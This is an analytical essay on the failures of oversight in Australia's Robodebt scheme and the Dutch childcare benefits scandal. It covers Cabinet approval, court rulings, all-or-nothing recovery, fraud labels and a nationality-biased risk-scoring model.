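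The Royal Commission recommended a statutory duty on agency heads and staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. It also recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation. These measures address concealment and undue influence over the text of the Ombudsman's reports, but they would do less to make an investigator press harder when an agency gives a poor answer.

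### Outside experts and an unfinished draft

In 2017 the government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's operational problems. The consultants prepared a critical report, but the government never took receipt of it. The tax office, which supplied the income figures, could also have acted as a check. One of its officials told the Royal Commission that the office had taken no specific steps to make sure that every use of the data was lawful under social security law. The office had tried to find out more about the scheme, but the department was not open with it.

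The tribunal's decisions eventually had some effect. In mid-2018 Human Services referred to Social Services a decision in which the member, relying on an article by Carney, had found averaging unlawful. Social Services then asked the law firm Clayton Utz for the opinion it received in draft in August. For the first time since the scheme began, the department responsible for the policy had outside legal advice that directly contradicted its practice.

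Nobody finalised the draft advice or acted on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme considered that it should at least have led to an immediate request for the Solicitor-General's advice, if not an immediate suspension of averaging. Masterton's lawsuit finally prompted that advice, which came in September 2019, 13 months after the draft. The Commission recommended that agencies either have draft advice finalised within three months of receiving it or record their reasons for not doing so. The deadline would not force anyone to follow the advice, but a named official would have to take responsibility for a decision to ignore it.

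### What Cabinet approved

The approval in March 2015 is the most important of the failed checks, because ministers could have refused the whole programme before it created any debts. The first document they received was a minute that officials in Human Services sent on 12 February to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. In it, the officials noted Social Services' advice that the plan would need legislative change. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the idea and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they said no legislation was required.

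While the departments worked on the proposal, Withnell told two Social Services officials that it would not involve averaging. Information Age reports that Withnell presented averaging as a last resort, as officers had used it for decades, which would have required no new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell knew all along automatic averaging would be central. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee then received the scheme in one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

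The number of planned reviews had not changed, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission reasoned from these figures that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that Human Services had dropped averaging or otherwise removed the need for legislation.

Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the Royal Commission, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which the government released in March 2026. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the body's inspector found this decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour then led the investigation and published the findings on 11 March 2026.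 IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view of Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services in 2015. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, quotes the sealed chapter on Morrison.

| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal omitted averaging and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct, by misleading Social Services officials |
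| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly acted in a way that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct, by misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Did not advise executives of the legal risk in 2017 because she knew they did not want the advice | No corrupt conduct |
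| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful | No corrupt conduct |

The difference is partly due to the inquiries' scope. The Royal Commission examined the whole scheme and everyone's responsibilities in it. Kilgour had to decide whether six people's conduct on specific occasions met a statutory definition of corruption, and someone could have failed in their job without meeting that definition. But the two inquiries also disagreed about facts. Kilgour was not satisfied that even Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might have persuaded Withnell by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no legislation.

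Holmes and Kilgour disagreed most sharply over Morrison. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Holmes referred Morrison for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. Kilgour did not accept that he should have noticed the proposal was misleading. Ministers were expected to rely on their departments, and both departments had failed to tell them that the law had to change.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), former minister Morrison welcomed the result as validation and expressed sympathy for those the scheme had harmed. He stressed that officials had conceived the scheme, that implementation began after he had left the portfolio, and that the original submission had included a pilot as a safeguard. The Royal Commission also found that departmental employees had conceived the scheme's essential features, although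 they did so in a political climate in which Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The pilot took place, but the rollout went ahead despite its alarming results.

In his statement, Morrison also blames Social Services for having "withheld" its advice that legislation was necessary. The final proposal did omit this advice, but the February minute had included it. A minister who had read the minute could have asked in March why the requirement had disappeared. But departments often revise proposals to remove legal obstacles, and a minister might reasonably have assumed that this had happened here. Kilgour's conclusion therefore seems defensible as a finding about honesty. It is less reassuring about Cabinet as a safeguard, since it means ministers could do what was expected of them and still approve an unlawful programme. A related criticism in Monash Lens is that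 ministers can escape responsibility by saying nobody advised them.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face prosecution. Investigators had compelled them to give evidence, so prosecutors could not use their most important admissions against them. Kilgour judged that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### Would a human in the loop have been enough?

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve an automated result, or can override it, before it takes effect. Robodebt's online phase calculated debts without one. An officer with an employer's payroll records would have caught errors like those in Amato's case.

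During the manual phase of 2015, staff followed the same rule that the software later applied, so their involvement did not make the resulting debts lawful. A human approval step in 2016 would probably have had much the same result if the officer could not look at old payslips and 20,000 new cases were arriving every week.

Effective human review would have required something closer to the old procedure, which would have limited the size of the programme. With capacity for fewer than 30,000 investigations a year, the department could not have run Robodebt as planned. A legal requirement for officers to obtain payroll evidence before raising a debt would have protected individuals and limited how many debts the department could raise, even without an explicit cap.

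Cabinet's approval is harder for the human-in-the-loop explanation to account for. The ministers on the committee had full authority to reject the scheme, but they approved it on misleading information. Another approver at that level would have added little without an independent source of advice. Information Age quotes a similar conclusion from Kilgour's investigation, that if officials had sought competent independent legal advice beforehand, Cabinet would very likely not have approved the scheme without a change in the law, "if at all".

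The Royal Commission recommended safeguards for automated decisions, but not that a person decide every case. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It also said agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

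Publishing the business rules would have been especially useful for Robodebt, because an outside expert could have seen that the software spread yearly pay across fortnights and compared this with the Social Security Act without waiting for someone to appeal. The proposed auditor is a less certain remedy. The recommendation does not list lawfulness among the things the auditor should examine, and a technical audit could have confirmed that the software divided by 26 correctly without checking whether the law allowed it. The Royal Commission dealt with legality in its separate recommendations on Cabinet proposals, which would require officials to attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needed new legislation, including advice from their own lawyers. Under that rule, the ministers who met on 25 March 2015 would have received the lawyers' warning of 18 December.

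## How small errors became large childcare debts in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority settled on its harshest rule despite legal advice recommending a milder approach. In 2009 it was investigating suspected fraud at several large childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, where parents could get childcare without paying a personal contribution. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. According to a 2020 report by the Dutch House of Representatives, the State Advocate recommended reducing the benefit and assessing each case individually, but considered the stricter option "arguable". The tax authority chose the stricter option because it believed the parents were committing fraud. Officials took the matter to the courts, hoping for a precedent, without putting the choice to ministers.

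The courts agreed with the officials, who then also applied the rule to parents who had paid most of their contribution and to parents who had only made an administrative mistake.

### One gap, a whole year's benefit

Parents who used a childminder needed a written agreement with the childminder and the agency that stated the hourly rate, the number of hours a year and the duration. Everyone had to sign the agreement and any later change to it, such as a new hourly rate. From July 2011 the Council of State, acting as the highest administrative court, held that an agreement missing any of these elements did not count. Without an agreement parents had no right to benefit, so a missing signature could cost them the whole year's benefit even if they had spent all of it on childcare.

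The tax authority was just as strict about payment. Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost of a year's care during that year or shortly afterwards. One parent who did not pay the contributions for 2008 and 2009 until 2013 lost the benefit for both years.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that childcare costs €12,000 for the year. The tax authority pays an advance of €10,000, and the parents have to pay the other €2,000. When officials check, the parents can prove payments of only €11,500.

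- All-or-nothing recovery: the parents have not proved the full cost, so their entitlement is zero and they must repay €10,000.
- Proportional recovery: their entitlement is €10,000 × (11,500 ÷ 12,000) = €9,583, so they must repay about €417.

The real calculation also depended on income and other variables. The table shows what happens in the example when the amount of proof changes.

| Proven payments | Reclaimed under all-or-nothing recovery | Reclaimed under proportional recovery |
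|---|---|---|
| €12,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| €11,500 | €10,000 | €417 |
| €9,000 | €10,000 | €2,500 |
| €6,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Nothing | €10,000 | €10,000 |

Parents who could not account for €500 owed as much as parents who had paid nothing. The tax authority ignored rounding differences but defined them narrowly. In one real case, the costs were €11,891 and the parent could prove €11,775.56. The tax authority set the benefit at zero because of the missing €115.44, about 1 per cent of the costs. In April 2019 the Council of State overturned that decision, partly because the parent had paid regularly every month. The €500 gap in the example is about 4 per cent of the costs, and it is doubtful that the same reasoning would have covered it.

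The rule was hardest on poor families. Families with lower incomes received larger benefits, so they also faced larger repayment demands, for money they had usually already paid to a childcare provider.

Some ministers and officials thought this was excessive. In October 2012 tax officials told Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, that parents in the De Appelbloesem case faced demands about as large as a normal annual salary. Weekers wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions and agreed to a plan that December. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery in another parent's case, and Weekers dropped the plan on his officials' advice.

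Tax officials tried again in late 2014 after another fraud case, De Parel. They proposed basing the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, agreed to phone Lodewijk Asscher, the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, if Asscher's officials objected. They objected in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, and he never called. Asscher told the inquiry that he had never seen the proposal.

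### CAF 11: from a suspect agency to its parents

In August 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue people who organised fraud. The team could not stop benefits itself, but it could make recommendations to the Benefits department. The investigation known as CAF 11 concerned Dadim, a childminding agency that a municipal health service had raised concerns about in 2011.

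Investigators visited 16 childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, before anyone had checked the records of the Dadim agency, the Benefits department decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. The official who issued the order also worked for the CAF team and gave little or no reason for it on the form. Investigators visited the agency in late May. After talking to the fiscal investigation service and prosecutors, they concluded there was no evidence of fraud there.

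The tax authority asked the parents for a large number of documents, and in almost every case it then confirmed that their benefits would stop. It also reclaimed what it had paid them for 2012, 2013 and 2014. One missing document could be enough for it to demand repayment of several years of benefits. From 1 September 2014 the parents could not apply again.

Many parents objected, but the tax authority had not told them which documents were missing or wrong, so they struggled to explain why the decision was mistaken. Officials left objections unanswered for up to two years without telling the parents about the delay.

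Stopping the payments also made it harder for parents to comply with the rules. A mother who could no longer afford the childminder after August could not prove that she had paid for the full year. The tax authority argued that she therefore had to repay the benefit for January to August. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected this argument in a CAF 11 case. It ruled that the tax authority had broken the rules on suspending payments, and that the mother needed to prove her costs only for the months before the stop. The court stressed that it was not applying a proportionality test, so all-or-nothing recovery remained in force for everyone else.

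Five days later Sandra Palmen, the Benefits department's technical coordinator, concluded in a memo that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Officials had stopped payments to the parents as a group, but the department's managers decided to examine each parent individually and required proof before they would put anything right. When Eva González Pérez, the parents' lawyer, went to settlement talks, she received another request for documents.

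The National Ombudsman, who had investigated the treatment of 232 of the families, recommended compensation in August 2017. A month later Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessary harm. He later called this answer idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, learned only in June 2019 that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. In November 2019 an advisory committee reported that the approach had involved institutional bias.

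### The 80/20 assumption

Senior tax officials had known since at least February 2014 that this approach would affect innocent parents. That month Hans Blokpoel, who led the CAF team, told the tax authority's anti-fraud managers that the team faced a dilemma because about 80 per cent of an agency's clients were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". Blokpoel told the 2020 inquiry that the figures were assumptions and that he had meant them as a warning. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach. At the same time, the managers made it easier to stop a benefit by requiring only reasonable doubt about a claim, rather than serious doubt as before.

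If the assumption had been correct for CAF 11, about 60 of the 302 parents would have been blameless. Veld said he had accepted the approach on condition that people could have wrong decisions corrected, but the slow handling of objections made this almost impossible. The managers also planned to tell politicians about the dilemma, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. The inquiry could not establish what had happened to it.

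In the De Parel case, officials later found, after dealing with objections, that 87 per cent of the parents had no right to childcare benefit. This figure appears to support the estimate, but under all-or-nothing recovery, one serious gap in the paperwork was enough for a parent to have no right to benefit. Such gaps were very common. When the Ministry of Social Affairs planned its own campaign against poor childminding agencies in 2014, it already knew that about 80 per cent of these agencies had no timesheets. Officials who counted every gap as a fault could therefore find most parents at fault without finding any fraud.

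The tax authority also had a financial reason to keep looking for errors. It received €25 million a year for extra checks on benefits and had to recoup the money by reducing incorrect payments. To meet this target in late 2018, it used staff who should have been handling objections. Agaath Cleyndert, who took over the Benefits department that December, had to decide on her second day whether to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

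### How parents got the fraud label

Parents who could not afford a repayment demand could ask for a personal payment plan, under which they paid what they could afford for 24 months. The tax authority then stopped actively collecting the rest, although it could deduct what remained from certain refunds and benefits for another three years.

Parents labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get such a plan. They had to repay the full debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the €10,000 debt in the example, each instalment would be about €417, the same amount they would have owed in total under proportional recovery. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The label could also prevent them from getting debt counselling.

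*Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (Auditdienst Rijk, 2021) defines intent as knowingly doing or failing to do something, which includes knowingly accepting a considerable risk. Gross negligence is culpability bordering on intent, such as serious carelessness by someone who should have realised that they might receive too much. Officials normally considered whether either term applied when someone asked for a personal repayment plan. They granted the plan if the debt was below a set amount, but were supposed to assess whether the person was culpable if it was above that amount.

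In a memo of 9 February 2016, the tax authority's national collection centre, LIC (2016), proposed to clear a backlog of about 7,000 requests quickly by giving the label, "without further check", to everyone with a childcare benefit debt of more than €3,000 for a single year. The auditors confirmed that the centre used this rule from 10 to 22 February. It labelled about 990 people in that period, about 920 of them without any substantive assessment. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the responsible state secretaries acknowledged that the rule's only purpose had been to keep the workload manageable.

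| Period | Childcare debt above which the label came into question | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 February 2016 | €1,500, though some people with smaller debts also got the label | Assessed culpability |
| 10–22 February 2016 | €3,000 for a year | Gave the label without a check |
| From 23 February 2016 | €10,000 for a year | Assessed culpability |
| From 8 November 2019 | None | Stopped assessing new requests, except after a final fine for culpable conduct or a criminal prosecution |

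The February rule affected a small share of the 25,000 to 35,000 people who received the label between 2012 and 2019. Officials were supposed to assess most of the others, but often did so poorly. Many of the staff were new or temporary and knew little about debt collection, and Auditdienst Rijk found no internal checks on whether they followed procedure. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because of the label, often without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason for the label was that parents had reported late that their child had stopped attending childcare. Not paying the full personal contribution could also count as culpable.

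In a random sample, the government found that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by its 2020 criteria. It could rarely show that it had been right to treat someone as culpable. Some of these people may still have been culpable, because the figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons or explain them to the parent.

All-or-nothing recovery also made the label more likely, because the thresholds applied to the amount a parent had to repay, however small the original error. A parent who owed €417 under proportional recovery would have been well below all of the thresholds. With a debt of €10,000, the same parent would have received the label automatically in mid-February 2016.

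Software played a larger part when people in debt sought a voluntary settlement with all their creditors. From March 2015 the collection centre used a program to prepare statements of what they owed. If a debt was above an upper limit, the program sent the debt counsellor a letter refusing to take part in the settlement, and staff did not have to assess the grounds for refusal. In practice the decision was automated, because a person looked at the case only if the debtor and the counsellor asked for a review. By July 2021 the tax authority had started to analyse about 400,000 of the statements. The full history of the label is still coming out. Rijksoverheid's *Memo's toets opzet of grove schuld (O/GS)* (2026) contains internal memos that the government released in March 2026 after an MP's request.

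### Why the courts upheld the rule

Under the Childcare Act, the amount of benefit depends on the parents' ability to pay and the cost of care. The Council of State took this to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost were entitled to nothing. Under section 26 of the general law on means-tested benefits, someone whose advance was too high owes the full amount reclaimed. The court concluded that the tax authority had to reclaim everything, because the law did not allow it to waive or reduce the debt.

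Parents argued that this was disproportionate. Dutch administrative law forbids decisions that harm people out of proportion to their purpose, but officials have to weigh harm against purpose only as far as more specific legislation allows. The court held that the benefits legislation left no room for this, so it never considered whether losing a whole year's benefit was a proportionate response to a small gap. It also rejected the argument that recovery violated the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not regard an advance as the parents' property.

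The court's reading of section 26 is easier to defend than its reading of the Childcare Act. Section 26 makes parents repay an entire overpayment, but the size of the overpayment depends on what they were entitled to. If officials had set the entitlement in the example at €9,583, full repayment would have been €417. The Childcare Act did not require them to set it at zero, and the government later acknowledged to parliament that nothing in the law explicitly ruled out a proportional benefit. The law professor Marseille told the 2020 inquiry that he thought section 26 was strict but could not find all-or-nothing recovery in the childcare legislation. The lack of a hardship clause, however, made it harder to spare parents once officials had calculated a large debt.

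It is less clear whether the tax authority could have changed course without the court. Marseille was convinced that judges would have accepted a milder policy, such as reclaiming 10 per cent of the benefit when a parent could not prove 10 per cent of the contribution. Zijlstra, another law professor, who analysed the rulings for the inquiry, thought this was conceivable but unlikely. The tax authority never tried a milder policy. In a case that led to an important ruling in June 2016, it told the court that the law gave it no discretion. It also opposed accepting proof of, for example, 95 per cent of the costs, arguing that any such percentage would be arbitrary and that parents might adjust their behaviour to it. The court agreed that there was no discretion, and officials and ministers cited its rulings as a reason not to change the practice.

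Zijlstra found only two authors who had criticised these rulings in legal journals before October 2019. But the judges did receive criticism from the Rotterdam court, the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council. A working group that reviewed the court's childcare judgments, discussed in De Bock's *Quality of court decisions in childcare allowance cases*, found that the judges had not responded sufficiently to this criticism and had not investigated the facts properly. The group did not examine whether the court had interpreted the law correctly.

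The Council of State abandoned that interpretation on 23 October 2019. One of the two cases concerned a family that had to repay €34,566. The tax authority argued that all-or-nothing recovery deterred parents from exaggerating their costs, because parents who risked losing only the excess might gamble on not being checked. The court accepted deterrence as a legitimate aim, but not as a reason to take away the whole benefit. This seems right, especially as the tax authority could already fine people for fraud. Under the new interpretation, officials could base the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid, and could reduce a repayment in special circumstances.

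The judges explained that many cases, together with reports published in 2016 and 2017, had shown them how serious the consequences were. Marseille found this unsatisfactory. Because the wording of the Childcare Act had not changed, he thought the court should have admitted that it had been misreading the Act. The government had begun to act before the court did. On 9 October, Snel and Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for childcare policy, decided to develop a proportional system, which they introduced by decree in December.

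### What the two parliamentary inquiries concluded

The 2020 committee had about five months to investigate what ministers and senior officials had known. Its remit did not include junior staff or the tax authority's use of nationality in risk profiles. The committee behind the 2024 report had two years and the broader task of explaining how government policy on fraud in benefits and social security had led to such treatment. The table compares their conclusions about each branch of government.

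| | 2020 inquiry | 2024 inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Passed highly inflexible laws without a hardship clause | Passed poor laws, failed to repair them and limited people's access to justice |
| Executive | Ran the benefit as a mass process and ignored individual circumstances | Acted unlawfully and was oblivious to the effect on people |
| Courts | Helped to perpetuate a practice harsher than the law prescribed | Knew of the devastating results and failed to protect people |

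The 2020 committee blamed much of the delay on the split of responsibility between the ministries of Social Affairs and Finance, which let each refer complaints to the other. Ministers heard about very large repayments, but usually in cases involving a particular agency suspected of fraud, and they did not ask how many other parents were in the same position. The committee found no evidence that officials had actively kept ministers informed about the intent or gross negligence label.

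The 2024 report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives was more critical of parliament. The committee found that MPs and journalists had helped push for tough action against fraud, and that the laws had blurred the difference between fraud and mistakes. It also blamed budget cuts and arrangements that made agencies pay for their own checks with the money they recovered. The committee warned that, because these patterns still existed, something similar could happen again "tomorrow". It recommended a right to personal contact with the government, better access to legal aid and eventually abolishing the benefits system.

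Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the Council of State's judicial division, responded to the criticism of the courts by calling it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgement on the highest administrative court. Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former National Ombudsman, sided with the committee and argued that the court had given the tax authority free rein. Dutch News reports that the court apologised to parents later that year.

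The 2024 committee also recommended separating the judicial division from the Council of State and making it part of the ordinary judiciary. The same institution would then no longer both advise on bills and judge cases under the resulting laws. But this change seems unlikely to have helped the parents, because the Council's own advisers had recommended a hardship clause, and its judges later cited the lack of one as a reason they could not help.

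## The Dutch risk score and the officials who reviewed its selections

The risk classification model helped determine whose papers officials checked for missing signatures or payments, and all-or-nothing recovery determined how much such a gap cost a family. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran the model every month on applications for childcare benefit and a separate rent benefit, just before paying out. Its stated purpose was to help claimants as well as prevent misuse. The director of the Benefits department told investigators that catching mistakes early would spare parents a large repayment after the end of the year, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

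### How the model scored applications

Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators from past experience and trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored new applications from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. Each round of training produced a scorecard that assigned points to every indicator. The model added up an application's points, and an application needed to look risky on several indicators to get a high score. The investigators obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019. The tax authority had not documented any earlier training.

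Some of the indicators were sensible enough. For the rent benefit, one was whether the stated rent was divisible by ten, probably because real rents are rarely round numbers, so a round one might mean the applicant had not copied it from the contract. For childcare, the model used the distance from home to the childcare provider, and the hours a parent would have to work to justify the care claimed.

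Accounts differ on how many applications the tax authority selected. One employee told the investigators that officials received the 100 with the highest scores. The tax authority had written elsewhere that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below it. Over the whole period the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications, or more than 300 a month, so 100 cannot have been the usual limit. Officials skipped high-scoring applications in which nothing had changed, those they had recently checked and those already under objection.

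In April 2022 the government sent parliament *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares the people officials checked because of the model with everyone receiving the benefit. The table shows averages for childcare benefit from 2015 to 2019, except in the last row, which shows medians. The citizen service number is the personal number the Dutch government issues to each resident.

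| | People selected | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the care claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The typical person selected was therefore a single parent on a low income, and had often recently arrived in the country. The analysis attributes part of this to the larger repayments that people on low incomes risked. That risk was a better reason to help them get their applications right than to subject them to a check in which one small error could cost them their whole allowance.

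Foreign nationals made up 21 per cent of those selected and 4 per cent of all recipients, while Dutch nationals made up 79 per cent and 96 per cent. Someone without Dutch nationality was therefore roughly six times as likely to be selected as a Dutch recipient. This comparison does not isolate the effect of nationality, because foreign nationals may also have had lower incomes or other characteristics that raised their scores.

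### What the official saw

The selected applications went to teams of officials, who checked them against the legal requirements. The officials could read what the parent had entered, contact the parent and ask for documents. They could also see the parent's nationality in the benefits system, because a foreign national's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence.

The officials who reviewed an application could not see why the model had selected it. The tax authority confirmed this to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in writing. If the main reason for the score was that the nursery was far from the parent's home, an official who knew this might have been able to settle the case with one phone call, for example by learning that the nursery was near the parent's work. Without the reason, the official had to search the whole file for anything wrong.

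The officials knew that they had been given a file because a computer had rated it high-risk, but they did not know the reasons for the rating. A reviewer who does not know the reasons may judge the papers with a more open mind. But the rating itself was the information most likely to make the officials suspicious, and they could not question it without the reasons.

The tax authority could have shown officials which indicators had contributed most to a score, because the scorecards listed the points for each one. Working out the reasons for a score years later is harder because the indicators and their points kept changing, one indicator could strengthen or weaken another, and the scores for 2014 can no longer be retrieved from the archive.

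### From a high score to a lost benefit

The model screened draft decisions. If it did not select an application, the software turned the draft into a formal decision and the tax authority paid. If it did, the draft waited for an official to review it. While they waited, new applicants received nothing, and parents who had only reported a change kept receiving the old amount. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known study of the model, states that selected parents had their benefits suspended, but this is true only of new applicants.

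The delay alone could harm parents. In the earlier example, parents with childcare costs of €12,000 a year expected €10,000 in benefit, or about €833 a month. While they waited for an official to review their application, they had to pay the full €1,000 a month themselves. If they fell behind on payments to the childcare provider, they risked losing the whole year's benefit. If the official approved the application, the tax authority included the benefit owed for the months of waiting in the first payment.

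The best evidence on what officials did next comes from the benefits department itself. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) (roughly, "results of the study of the consequences of manual processing"), staff who had never handled the model's selections went through 1,200 of these files and 1,200 files from other kinds of checks. Two professors reviewed the design and the results. Half of the model's files concerned childcare benefit:

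- In 448 of the 600 files, officials had sent the parent a letter asking for information.
- In 221 of those 448 cases, the parent did not reply or did not reply fully.
- Officials sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221 cases.

The researchers treated a missing reminder as a disadvantage because officials went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. Two-thirds of the parents who did not reply fully got no reminder, so they had no second chance before the decision. The sample included set numbers of files with each outcome, so these proportions may differ somewhat from those for all selections.

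Across all of the model's selections, officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. This figure is a poor measure of the model's success because it includes people who never answered and people whose papers had a minor gap, and the tax authority had no random sample of unselected applications to compare it with. If the developers used such outcomes as new examples of incorrect applications, the model would have been trained partly to select people who do not answer letters.

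The nearly 93,000 selections led to only about 3,700 objections, or 4 per cent, and 334 court appeals. Like the low appeal rate in Robodebt's pilot, these low numbers are weak evidence that the decisions were right.

### Nationality data and two separate fines

The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017 that the tax authority was recording second nationalities. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it had no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Benefits admitted that this answer had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

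The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three unlawful uses of nationality. The tax authority had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which were irrelevant to their entitlement. It had also used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and its officials had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The regulator found the last two uses discriminatory as well as unlawful.

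The data protection authority's finding on the risk model depended on whether the tax authority needed to know applicants' nationality. Foreign nationals must be lawfully resident to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for that. It treated everyone without Dutch nationality as riskier, including people fully entitled to the benefit. The data protection authority concluded that the tax authority could have used the data less intrusively. According to the scorecards, the model used nationality from March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, although the tax authority said this had started in 2013. The developers dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. They do not appear to have had any legal or ethical objection to it.

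Removing it seems to have made little difference. When officials examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019, after the change, 21 per cent still belonged to people without Dutch nationality, who made up under 5 per cent of other recipients. One likely reason is that the model also used the age of the citizen service number. According to the tax authority's privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. People born there normally have a number as old as they are, while immigrants receive one on arrival. An indicator that stands in for another characteristic is called a proxy, and proxies are why deleting a sensitive field from a model often fails to remove the discrimination.

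In the third unlawful use, officials searched their databases by hand for applicants of particular nationalities. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they requested data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In July 2013 an official also asked for a monthly overview of applicants' nationalities to spot sudden increases. The data protection authority could not establish how often anyone had run this search, because an employee had deleted the files.

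In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance, who was legally responsible for the data, €2.75 million for all three uses. In a letter to parliament that month, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for the benefits, recalled endorsing the authority's conclusions when its report came out. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that the tax authority should have deleted the second nationalities in January 2014, when the new population register stopped listing them for Dutch citizens.

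The risk model was separate from the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), though people often confuse the two. The FSV was a list on which the tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud by taxpayers in general, including benefit recipients. Staff entered the suspicions themselves, and being on the list could count against someone who later asked for help with a debt. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the list. The regulator found that the list had no legal basis, that some of the information was wrong or out of date, and that the tax authority had kept the data too long and secured it poorly.

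| | Risk classification model | Fraud-signal list (FSV) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | A score for each application for rent or childcare benefit | Suspicions about individual people |
| How people got there | Software compared applications with past examples | Staff recorded a suspicion |
| People affected | More than 80,000 selected for a check | About 270,000 listed |
| End of use | Last monthly run in November 2019; formally stopped in July 2020 | February 2020 |
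| Fine | Part of the €2.75 million | €3.7 million |

Both systems marked people as risks without their knowledge, but only the model used machine learning. A rule about machine learning would therefore not have applied to the other system, which was larger.

### How far the scandal was algorithmic

Amnesty International argues that the model amounted to racial profiling because using nationality as a risk factor assumed that people of some origins were more likely to break the rules. The government replied that asking whether someone was a Dutch citizen was not the same as using their nationality. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since a model that gives foreigners higher risk scores distinguishes by nationality even if it ignores which country they come from.

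Amnesty's other main complaint was that the risk score was opaque. Neither the official nor the parent knew what had raised the score, so the parent could not contest it. Journalists and MPs could not find out how the model worked. Amnesty therefore called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that affect people's rights, and on "black box" systems in high-risk areas such as detecting benefit fraud.

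These criticisms of the model are largely convincing, but they do not show that it caused the scandal. Amnesty does not claim that it did, and calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair. Later accounts have sometimes been less careful. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds, and states that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. But the data protection authority found that the model did not use second nationalities, so a Dutch citizen who also had a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch. Bouwmeester's explanation for why the affair lasted so long, weak control by parliament and the courts, fits the evidence better.

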